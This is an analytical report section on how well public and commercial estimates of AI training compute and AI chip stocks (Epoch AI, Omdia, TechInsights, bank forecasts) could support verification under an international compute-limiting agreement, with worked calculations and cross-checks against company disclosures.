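Epoch AI gives each record an uncertainty label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Figures that the developer published are Confident, and so are most in which the analyst guessed only the utilisation. Records are Likely when the missing details matter more. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, did not report the arithmetic format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Speculative records rest almost entirely on plausible ranges or second-hand reports.

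Suppose the central estimate for a model is 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. To turn the label into a probability, assume that the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side. For a Likely record, the interval extends a factor of 10, which is 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.61. The distance from the estimate down to the threshold is the logarithm of 2, or 0.30, which is about half a standard deviation. A normal distribution has 69% of its mass above that point. In general, with k for the factor in the label and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

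probability of exceeding the threshold = Φ(1.645 × log(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ log k)

| Label | k | 90% interval around 2×10^25 FLOP | Probability above 10^25 | Estimate needed for the whole interval to exceed 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 6.7×10^24 to 6.0×10^25 | 85% | 3×10^25 |
| Likely | 10 | 2.0×10^24 to 2.0×10^26 | 69% | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 | 6.5×10^23 to 6.2×10^26 | 63% | 3.1×10^26 |

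A Speculative estimate of twice the limit thus means that the model is only moderately more likely than not to exceed it. A model that appears to comply, with an estimate of half the limit, still has a 15%, 31% or 37% chance of being over it, depending on the label. Besides its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI names 22 that it believes are below that threshold, though it cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it.

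The labels are crude, so a treaty body should read a record's notes before relying on it. A single label covers compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label puts the low end of GPT-4's 90% interval at about 7×10^23 FLOP, below even MIRI's Strict Threshold, though the leaked chip figures make that very hard to believe. The notes sometimes give a narrower range. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP from the company's comment that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

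Companies have not disclosed nearly enough figures to show whether nine in ten true values fall inside the intervals, and the disclosures so far are scattered and often indirect. Inflection, an American start-up, said that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4×10^24 FLOP, less than the 10^25 that Inflection had reported for the model's weaker predecessor. If the newer model took at least as much compute as the older one, and the 40% is right, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10^25, about a fifth more than the estimate. The small gap is mild reassurance at best, since Inflection may itself have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

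### How much companies still disclose

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10^25 FLOP in training. It had figures for 25 of them, but only Inflection-2's was a total published by the developer. Nine models had a "high-precision" label. Three of these were Chinese, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The eight models without figures included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models of that year. Epoch AI's staff placed these eight above the threshold because they performed well and their developers had plenty of chips.

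In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. No closed model from 2026 had a higher published estimate. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3×10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Someone may instead have done a much larger run for which outsiders have no figures. Public data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and that is a serious weakness in the main source for the quantity that an agreement would limit.

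The estimate for Grok 4 is shaky. Epoch AI puts the training at 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled it up. Epoch says xAI's public statements are often vague. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports one of the firmer ones, that Grok 4 took ten times as much compute as Grok 3 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching certain goals. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours would produce the estimated 5×10^26 operations only if utilisation were about 57%, above the usual range, so either some of the training was in 8-bit or one of the two estimates is off. Transformer mentions a claim, which it considers dubious, that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, and other estimates closer to 10^26.

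Epoch AI has also begun to estimate how much computing each leading developer uses in total. Its median estimate for OpenAI in December 2025 is about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. A tenth of that, running for three months in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, would be enough to match the computing used to train Grok 4. Such estimates help a treaty body judge what a company could train, but they don't show what it has actually trained.

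Developers who publish their models are more open, but many still don't disclose which chips they used for training. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the descriptions, code and papers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as of early May 2026. They found no sign of the chips used to train more than 40% of the models. The true share without disclosure may be higher, because the search accepted mentions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence, and a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model.

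Most of these popular downloads are probably far too small to concern a treaty, so the result is better evidence of documentation habits than of practice at the frontier. The hardware formula also needs more inputs than the make of chip. Still, Ríos and colleagues found a similar gap among the most advanced models. According to news reports, DeepSeek trained its V4 model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, yet its technical documents do not mention the Huawei chips. Without the proportions of each, an analyst would not know which peak speed to use.

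### What counts as one training run

All these figures are based on the assumption that a model has one training run with a clear beginning and end. That was roughly true when developers used nearly all their training compute for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training.

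New post-training methods can make a compute threshold a less reliable guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. It roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would therefore have put more scrutiny on the weaker one.

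Post-training also makes the estimates less accurate. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and is trained on the good ones. Generating answers takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so the factor of six no longer applies to all the tokens. Chips also run less efficiently during generation. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for this phase in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so uncertainty about utilisation alone can put the hardware formula off by a factor of several.

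Whether DeepSeek's R1 counts as a small or a large training run depends on whether the compute used to train its base model, V3, is included. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that post-training V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to CTV News. That figure excludes the cost of V3, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or between 5×10^21 and 10^23 FLOP using Denain and Wu's two ranges for utilisation. R1's post-training would probably have been legal under MIRI's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, even though R1 and V3 together took about 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the Strict Threshold. Epoch AI's database has a column for post-training compute, but Epoch AI has filled it in for only 7% of models.

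Developers also use distillation, in which they train one model on the answers of another and so gain some of the benefit of the compute used to train the first. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, although R1 itself descends from V3. Distillation across companies is harder to trace. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards the total for a smaller model trained on its output, and leaves the question open. Counting it in full could put almost any model over the limit. But if it doesn't count, a developer could train one large model before the agreement took effect and use it to train a series of small, legal ones.

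The final training run is also a small part of a developer's computing. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The latter two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock market filings. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs' share of computing operations may differ from their share of spending because chips tend to run less efficiently during experiments. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

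An agreement could avoid some of these problems by specifying what parties must declare. Parties could report operations and chip-hours separately for pretraining and post-training, along with the active parameters, the number of tokens, and every earlier model whose weights or answers were used to make the new one. A treaty body could then check the pretraining figure with both formulas, as outsiders can already do for DeepSeek-V3. It would still rely on the parties to name every teacher model, because it could not detect an omission with either formula.

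## Open estimates of how many AI chips exist and who holds them

Chip sales are easier to trace publicly than training runs because they appear in the accounts of listed companies. Epoch AI uses those accounts to estimate how many AI chips the main designers have sold since 2022. It also estimates which companies own the chips and how many five leading developers use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data, the total reached about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, with over 10 million of them sold that year.

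### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. Each quarter it reports its revenue from "compute", which covers chips and servers but not most of the networking equipment that links them. It rarely gives the revenue from each generation of chip, so analysts at Epoch AI infer the split from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They then divide each generation's revenue by an estimated price:

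chips sold ≈ compute revenue × hardware share × generation's share ÷ average price

For example, Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal year 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025) was $102.3 billion. Software and cloud services account for a few per cent of that, and subtracting 3% leaves $99.2 billion. About 13% of this, or $12.9 billion, came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. The newly launched Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion. The other $75.3 billion came from the H100 and the similar H200, both from the Hopper generation.

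| Chips | Revenue | Price range | Chips sold at the middle price | Chips sold across the price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $75.3 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 2.7 million | 2.4–3.0 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 1.1 million | 0.9–1.3 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 0.3 million | 0.26–0.33 million |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data also gives about 2.7 million Hoppers for 2024. The match shows that an outsider can reproduce the figure, which is one of the seven tests, but both calculations use the same prices, so it doesn't show that the figure is right.

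The last column of the table varies only the price. Epoch AI also varies the other inputs. Its simulation picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90% interval. For example, in the data that Epoch AI generated on 28 January 2026, the estimate for sales of Nvidia's A100 in the third quarter of 2022 is 215,200, with an interval from 165,507 to 279,450. Most of the intervals are wider and extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

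Those ranges depend on judgement, above all about prices. Nvidia doesn't publish a price list, and press reports often don't make clear whether a quoted price is for a chip or for a chip's share of a complete server. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server cost 38% more than its chips alone. Nvidia seems to sell only a minority of its chips in complete servers, so Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for the difference instead of modelling it.

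The split between generations matters even more for computing power. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100e (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). At the middle prices, a billion dollars buys about 35,000 Hoppers, equal to 35,000 H100e, or about 27,000 Blackwells, equal to 68,000 H100e. An analyst who attributes a billion dollars of revenue to Blackwell instead of Hopper therefore nearly doubles the estimated computing power, even though the number of chips falls.

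### Google, AMD and Amazon

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges production. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom chips make up about 65–70% of its AI revenue. After subtracting roughly $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom, Epoch AI attributes $7–7.5 billion of the custom-chip revenue to Google.

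Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the chip's silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. If the margin is 60% of the selling price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. Plausible margins of 50–65% give prices from $2,000 to about $2,900. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's results, but one research firm put the seventh-generation TPU at $8,000, compared with Epoch AI's $12,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would imply 50% more of those chips.

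Google's purchases have grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips are also faster.

AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and ordinary server processors together. It disclosed that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025 the analysts had to assume that they made up 25% to 40% of data center revenue. Prices are also uncertain. Estimates for the MI325X, for example, range from $10,000 to $20,000.

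Amazon mostly keeps its Trainium chips for its own cloud, so their number can't be estimated by dividing sales revenue by price. Epoch AI relies instead on Amazon's statement in its February 2026 results that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The word could mean delivered or running, and Epoch AI suggests a margin of error of perhaps 10%.

The dataset also covers the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, but leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips probably amount to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. That matters little for studying trends, but with a total of 20 million H100e, the omission could be close to 2 million.

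### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell chips through October, not counting China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the usual count would be 3 million Blackwell chips. These are the best reference values any chip designer has provided for the sales data.

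| Shipped through October 2025, outside China | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The total number of chips is nearly right because the two errors offset each other, but they do so less in H100e because the model undercounts the more powerful chips. Epoch AI suggests it may have allotted too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper, weaker Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumed, which would make the H100e gap smaller than the table shows.

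The Hopper result isn't an independent test. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the analysts found a bug in January 2026 that had made the program use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been.

The revenue figures also differ. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas the model's estimate of their revenue is about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean about 5 million chips. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but the rest is unexplained.

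The Blackwell figure is a better test because Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to close the gap. Nvidia's figure of 3 million packages is 18% above Epoch's 2.54 million, well within the typical factor of 1.5. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 2.54 million packages would contain about 5 million pieces of silicon and Huang said 6 million.

An error of 15% is good for an estimate made from public accounts, but it amounts to 460,000 chips. SpaceX built its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis in phases of about 110,000 Blackwell-generation chips each, so the error equals about four phases. CoreWeave, the largest cloud company specialising in AI, owned about 520,000 chips of all types at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 460,000 Blackwells could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 13 days. Under the MIRI draft, even seven of these chips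 together would have to be in a monitored facility. A party to an agreement could hide 460,000 chips without making the global sales estimate look wrong, although nobody suggests that these chips are missing.

Few other open estimates exist for comparison. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts rapid AI progress, models chip production from supply-chain bottlenecks. It projects a tenfold increase to 100 million H100e between March 2025 and December 2027, which implies about 10 million in March 2025. Subtracting 2025 sales from Epoch AI's total leaves a little under 10 million at the end of 2024, so the two roughly agree. Older figures need more care because the definition of H100e has changed. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), defined it by 16-bit speed, whereas the current datasets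 use 8-bit speed.

### Two large revisions

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon published its own figure a month later, and in March Epoch cut its estimate to 1.4 million, which means the original was too high by a factor of 1.8.

The analysts had based their estimate on two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, which they could track through satellite images and Amazon's statements. They now estimate that the two sites held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. That would be about 40% of a total of 2.5 million, but nearly three-quarters of a total of 1.4 million. The sites gave a reasonable lower limit, and most of the error probably came from guessing how many chips were elsewhere.

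A typical interval around the original estimate of 2.5 million, a factor of 1.5 in either direction, would have had a lower bound of about 1.7 million, above Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. The current documentation includes an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million based on data center evidence, which just includes Amazon's figure. But that model's central estimate is 1.9 million, so it can't have produced the original estimate. To its credit, Epoch AI says it has the least confidence in its Trainium estimate.

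Under an agreement, the original estimate could have led to a false accusation. If a declaration had included Amazon's 1.4 million chips, the tracker would have made it look as if another 1.1 million, or about 700,000 H100e, were missing. The revised estimate comes from Amazon's own statement, so a treaty body couldn't use it to check that statement.

In the other large revision, in January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing power of TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only about 5%. Experts had told Epoch that Google's production lines switch quickly from one version to the next, so more of the chips had to be recent, faster ones. A typical uncertainty interval around the old estimate would have included the new one. A treaty body that used H100e would have had to raise Google's total by more than a third, while one that only counted chips would have seen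 little change.

### From sales to owners

Epoch AI estimates who bought the chips by starting from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that about half of its data center revenue came from large cloud providers, which Epoch takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch then uses market analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data center revenue. Through 2024, these were about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

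These shares are partly guesswork, and the analysts check them against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller share of Meta's fast-growing spending than the year before. The analysts thought this unlikely while Meta was expanding its AI work, so they raised its share to about 13%. The 2024 share can be partly checked against Meta's announcement in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would be 12.5% of estimated sales. Meta never confirmed whether it bought them.

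Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If they make up a share h of the market and receive a discount d, they get (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as they would at the average price. If they make up half the market and receive a discount of 5–10%, they get about 3–6% more chips.

Ownership figures are much more accurate when companies disclose their holdings. CoreWeave has published its chip count and power capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that it holds 852,000 H100e, with an interval of only 811,000 to 866,000. But about a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold belongs to a group with no complete breakdown by owner, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and projects backed by non-US governments. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so this group holds more than 3 million.

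Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records an error in this remainder. The analysts calculate "Other" owners' chips by subtracting the named companies' chips from the total, but they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips properly. Until they corrected this in April 2026, "Other" and the overall total were both too high by about 1 million H100e, around 5% of the overall total and a much larger share of "Other". The error was small compared with the typical interval, but it inflated the category that inspectors would probably want to investigate first.

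It also seems to have affected a widely quoted statistic. Epoch AI first reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle controlled about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and now puts their share at 71%. Removing 1 million H100e from a total of 21 million would by itself raise a share of two-thirds to 70%.

### From owners to users

The Chip Users data, released in September 2026, estimate how many chips AI labs use rather than how many companies own. Google owns far more chips than its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can use, because it rents many to customers and runs its search and advertising systems on others. Meta likewise uses much of its computing to recommend posts and advertisements. To estimate what the two companies' labs used at the end of 2025, Epoch AI excluded chips that were probably not yet running, then estimated each lab's share of the rest.

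| Step | Google, H100e (90% interval) | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Meta, H100e (90% interval) | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by the company | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85) | 1.4 | 2.31 million (1.87–2.84) | 1.5 |
| In operation | 3.42 million (2.62–4.55) | 1.7 | 1.72 million (1.31–2.29) | 1.7 |
| Used by its AI lab | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 2.5 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 2.7 |

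The uncertainty grows at each step, and the last step, estimating how much of a company's computing its AI lab uses, adds the most. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025. The analysts assume that DeepMind used about 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Meta has given no comparable figure, and Epoch AI calls its range for Meta's lab, 33–80% of the company's chips, "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

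Even the interval in the first row of the table may be too narrow. The simulation treats errors in the estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and its TPUs as independent, so they partly cancel out. If both estimates were wrong in the same direction, the interval for Google's total would run from about 4.0 to 6.1 million.

The estimate for OpenAI avoids most of this chain because OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The close match is encouraging, but for the end of 2024 the same methods give 384,000 and 506,000, about a third apart. Anthropic's figure, 1.19 million, depends on a less neutral source, an OpenAI memo to investors estimating how much power Anthropic had.

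Chips can also change users without being sold. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. The deal transferred the use of about 280,000 H100e from one developer to another. An agreement that limits how much compute each developer can use would therefore require access to rental contracts.

### What sales figures leave out

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ownership data does not cover which countries the chips are in. American companies often build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. The data would therefore not measure the right quantity for a cap on the chips in each party's territory. A separate dataset shows where many large data centers are, but it covers only a minority of the world's AI chips.

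Many of the chips in the sales total are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Assembly, transport and installation can then take weeks or months. Assuming a delay of one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The other 4 million were more than twice what OpenAI was using. The sales total also excludes the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held at that time.

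Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales total. This makes little difference while sales are growing fast, because most of the chips are new. It would matter much more under an agreement that stopped or sharply cut production. The chips typically last three to six years, so many would fail or be scrapped within a few years. The sales total would still include them, and the trackers would increasingly overstate the installed base.

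Resale is harder to follow than any of these. Even Nvidia has to estimate who ends up with the chips it sells through server makers and distributors. Epoch AI assumes that the largest customers kept what Nvidia attributed to them, and it did not add a separate estimate of chips smuggled into China until April 2026. If a party claimed that its apparent excess of chips had been resold abroad, the treaty body would have to ask for invoices and shipping records, because the sales data couldn't confirm or disprove the claim.

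## Commercial estimates of chip shipments

Market research firms and banks also estimate how many AI chips companies make and buy. They usually keep the full data for paying clients and release a few headline numbers, which reach the public through newspapers and trade websites. Epoch AI uses many of these numbers in its estimates, so a treaty body that cites only open data, such as Epoch AI's, would still rely on commercial estimates.

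### How the firms count

Omdia starts with data on servers. In *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, its analysts Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis use the firm's Data Center Server Tracker to put worldwide server revenue at $25.5 billion for the third quarter of 2023. To estimate who buys Nvidia's chips, Omdia combines companies' capital spending, server shipments and information from vendors and distributors, according to Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*. Outsiders can look up the capital spending but can't check what distributors tell Omdia.

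TechInsights publishes market reports, such as *Data-Center AI Chip Market 2023 Year-End and Q4 2023 Update*, and takes products apart. It dismantled a Huawei phone, for example, and identified the manufacturing process used for its main chip. A teardown can reveal a chip's size, memory and probable cost, but not how many exist, so TechInsights needs other evidence to estimate volumes. According to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*, it estimated Google's TPU business from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue and from how Google uses the chips, then applied a market price.

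SemiAnalysis publishes articles on chip costs and production, and sells detailed models, including one that tracks data centers partly with satellite images. Companies buy this model to make forecasts and to follow construction and energy use, but it isn't public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

TrendForce publishes some findings for free but charges for its reports, such as *Advanced Packaging* (2026), whose full text is available only to paying subscribers. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports TrendForce's view that Nvidia secured factory capacity early while Google ran short of components. IDC sells server data similar to Omdia's. Analysts at banks such as Morgan Stanley and UBS write notes for clients, and journalists quote single figures from them. Analysts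 can also consult customs records, but a customs category usually covers many products besides AI chips.

### Counting chips at the packaging plant

Some analysts count what factories can make instead of what companies buy. In a step called advanced packaging, manufacturers join an AI chip's logic silicon to stacks of fast memory. The leading chips use CoWoS, a packaging process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains.

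Packaging is a good place to count because little else uses it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. The basic calculation is:

chips ≈ packaging wafers × chips per wafer × yield

The wafers are silicon discs that each hold several chips, and the yield is the share of chips that work after packaging.

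TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. Epoch AI uses figures from TrendForce and the trade publications SemiWiki and DigiTimes, which put capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity grows steadily from the midpoint of the first range to the midpoint of the second, it averages 85,000 wafers a month, or about 1.02 million wafers over 2026.

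Morgan Stanley had forecast demand of about 1 million wafers for the same year in a July 2025 note, with Nvidia needing 595,000, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). The bank expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million chips, or about nine for each wafer. Ten chips per wafer and a yield of 90%, for example, would give that result:

595,000 × 10 × 0.9 ≈ 5.4 million

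The figures of ten chips per wafer and a 90% yield are only illustrative, but the estimate is sensitive to both. A yield of 95% would add about 300,000 chips. If Nvidia made its chips larger, so that only eight fitted on a wafer, the total would fall by about 1.1 million.

Analysts also disagree about the number of wafers. Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to process about 510,000 of Nvidia's 595,000 wafers. UBS put Nvidia's demand at 678,000, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. DigiTimes reported bookings of 800,000 to 850,000, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.

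| Forecaster | Nvidia's wafers at TSMC in 2026 | Chips at nine per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 510,000 | 4.6 million |
| UBS | 678,000 | 6.1 million |
| DigiTimes | 800,000–850,000 | 7.2–7.7 million |

The highest figure exceeds the lowest by about 3 million chips. Nvidia may have ordered more after Morgan Stanley's note, and a company can book wafers that the factory never processes. DigiTimes' figure would be about 80% of the 1.02 million wafers estimated above, which is a large share for one customer.

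Analysts can do a similar calculation with memory, but the result is even rougher. Micron, one of the main suppliers, put the world market for high-bandwidth memory at about $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At $10–20 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for 12 to 25 million H200s, which carry 141 gigabytes each.

Factory figures also count unsold chips. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. These would count towards a limit on production but not a limit on what data center owners hold.

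### Checking the firms against Nvidia and Meta

Omdia's best-known estimate is of who bought Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024. It put Microsoft's purchases at 485,000, more than twice Meta's, according to a Financial Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue. To compare the two estimates, the table below converts Bloomberg's shares into numbers of chips, using Epoch AI's estimates that data centers brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue and that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers, excluding models made for China.

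| Buyer | Omdia, Hoppers bought in 2024 | Bloomberg's share of Nvidia's revenue | Share converted to Hoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 19% | 580,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 | 9.3% | 290,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.5% | 230,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 5.6% | 170,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | No estimate | No estimate |

The two agree on the ranking and almost exactly on Google, but for Meta the converted figure is nearly 30% higher than Omdia's.

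Three months after Omdia published its estimate, a slide from NVIDIA (2025) showed that the top four American cloud companies took 1.3 million Hoppers in 2024. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) identifies them as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Omdia's figures for the same four add up to 975,000, a quarter below Nvidia's. Omdia may have missed deliveries late in the year because it published in December, and Nvidia may count a chip when it ships to a server maker rather than when the server reaches the buyer.

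Bloomberg's shares come closer after two corrections. The American companies had no use for the slower chips that Nvidia made for China, so their share of the other chips was higher than their share of revenue. They also paid less per chip than smaller buyers. With both corrections, the shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Google convert to about 1.2 million Hoppers. Adding Omdia's figure for Oracle gives about 1.3 million. The close match is partly luck, because the conversion relies on Epoch AI's rough estimate of total sales.

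Omdia's estimates were much less accurate for chips that companies design for themselves. It estimated that Meta deployed 1.5 million of its MTIA chips in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips than anybody*. In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands", as Epoch AI notes. If Meta was counting every MTIA chip it had deployed to date, Omdia's figure for 2024 alone was at least 50% too high, and perhaps several times the actual number.

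Omdia also estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024. Epoch AI thinks this would include about 1 million older chips, whereas production data from SemiAnalysis suggest about 200,000. The older chips are weak, so this fivefold difference has little effect on estimates of Amazon's total computing power. It would matter under a treaty that counted chips without adjusting for their speed.

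### Obstacles to citing them

Differences in what firms count can look like disagreements about how many chips were shipped. TechInsights found that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data center GPUs, the type of chip it sells for AI, in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023*. For the third quarter of that year, Omdia counted nearly 500,000 of Nvidia's flagship A100s and H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Four quarters at that rate would total about 2 million, a little over half of TechInsights' figure. The most likely explanation is that TechInsights also counted Nvidia's cheaper data center chips, which Omdia's figure leaves out.

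TechInsights' figures for 2023 can't be reconciled without their definitions. Its *Data-Center AI Chip Market* puts the whole market at $17.7 billion, with 65%, or about $11.5 billion, going to Nvidia. Dividing that by the 3.76 million Nvidia chips in TechInsights' shipment count gives about $3,100 each, but an H100 cost well over $20,000. Nvidia reported $38.9 billion of compute revenue for almost the same period. The market report must therefore cover a much narrower category than the shipment count.

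Companies also change the units they report in. The Nvidia slide compares 1.3 million Hoppers with 3.6 million Blackwells "so far" in 2025, but Nvidia had by then started counting each Blackwell package as two GPUs. Counted the usual way, there were 1.8 million Blackwells, which is 38% more than the Hoppers rather than almost three times as many. Futuriom describes these Blackwells as already bought, while Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) describes them as ordered. Treating orders as deliveries would greatly overstate how many chips the buyers had at that point.

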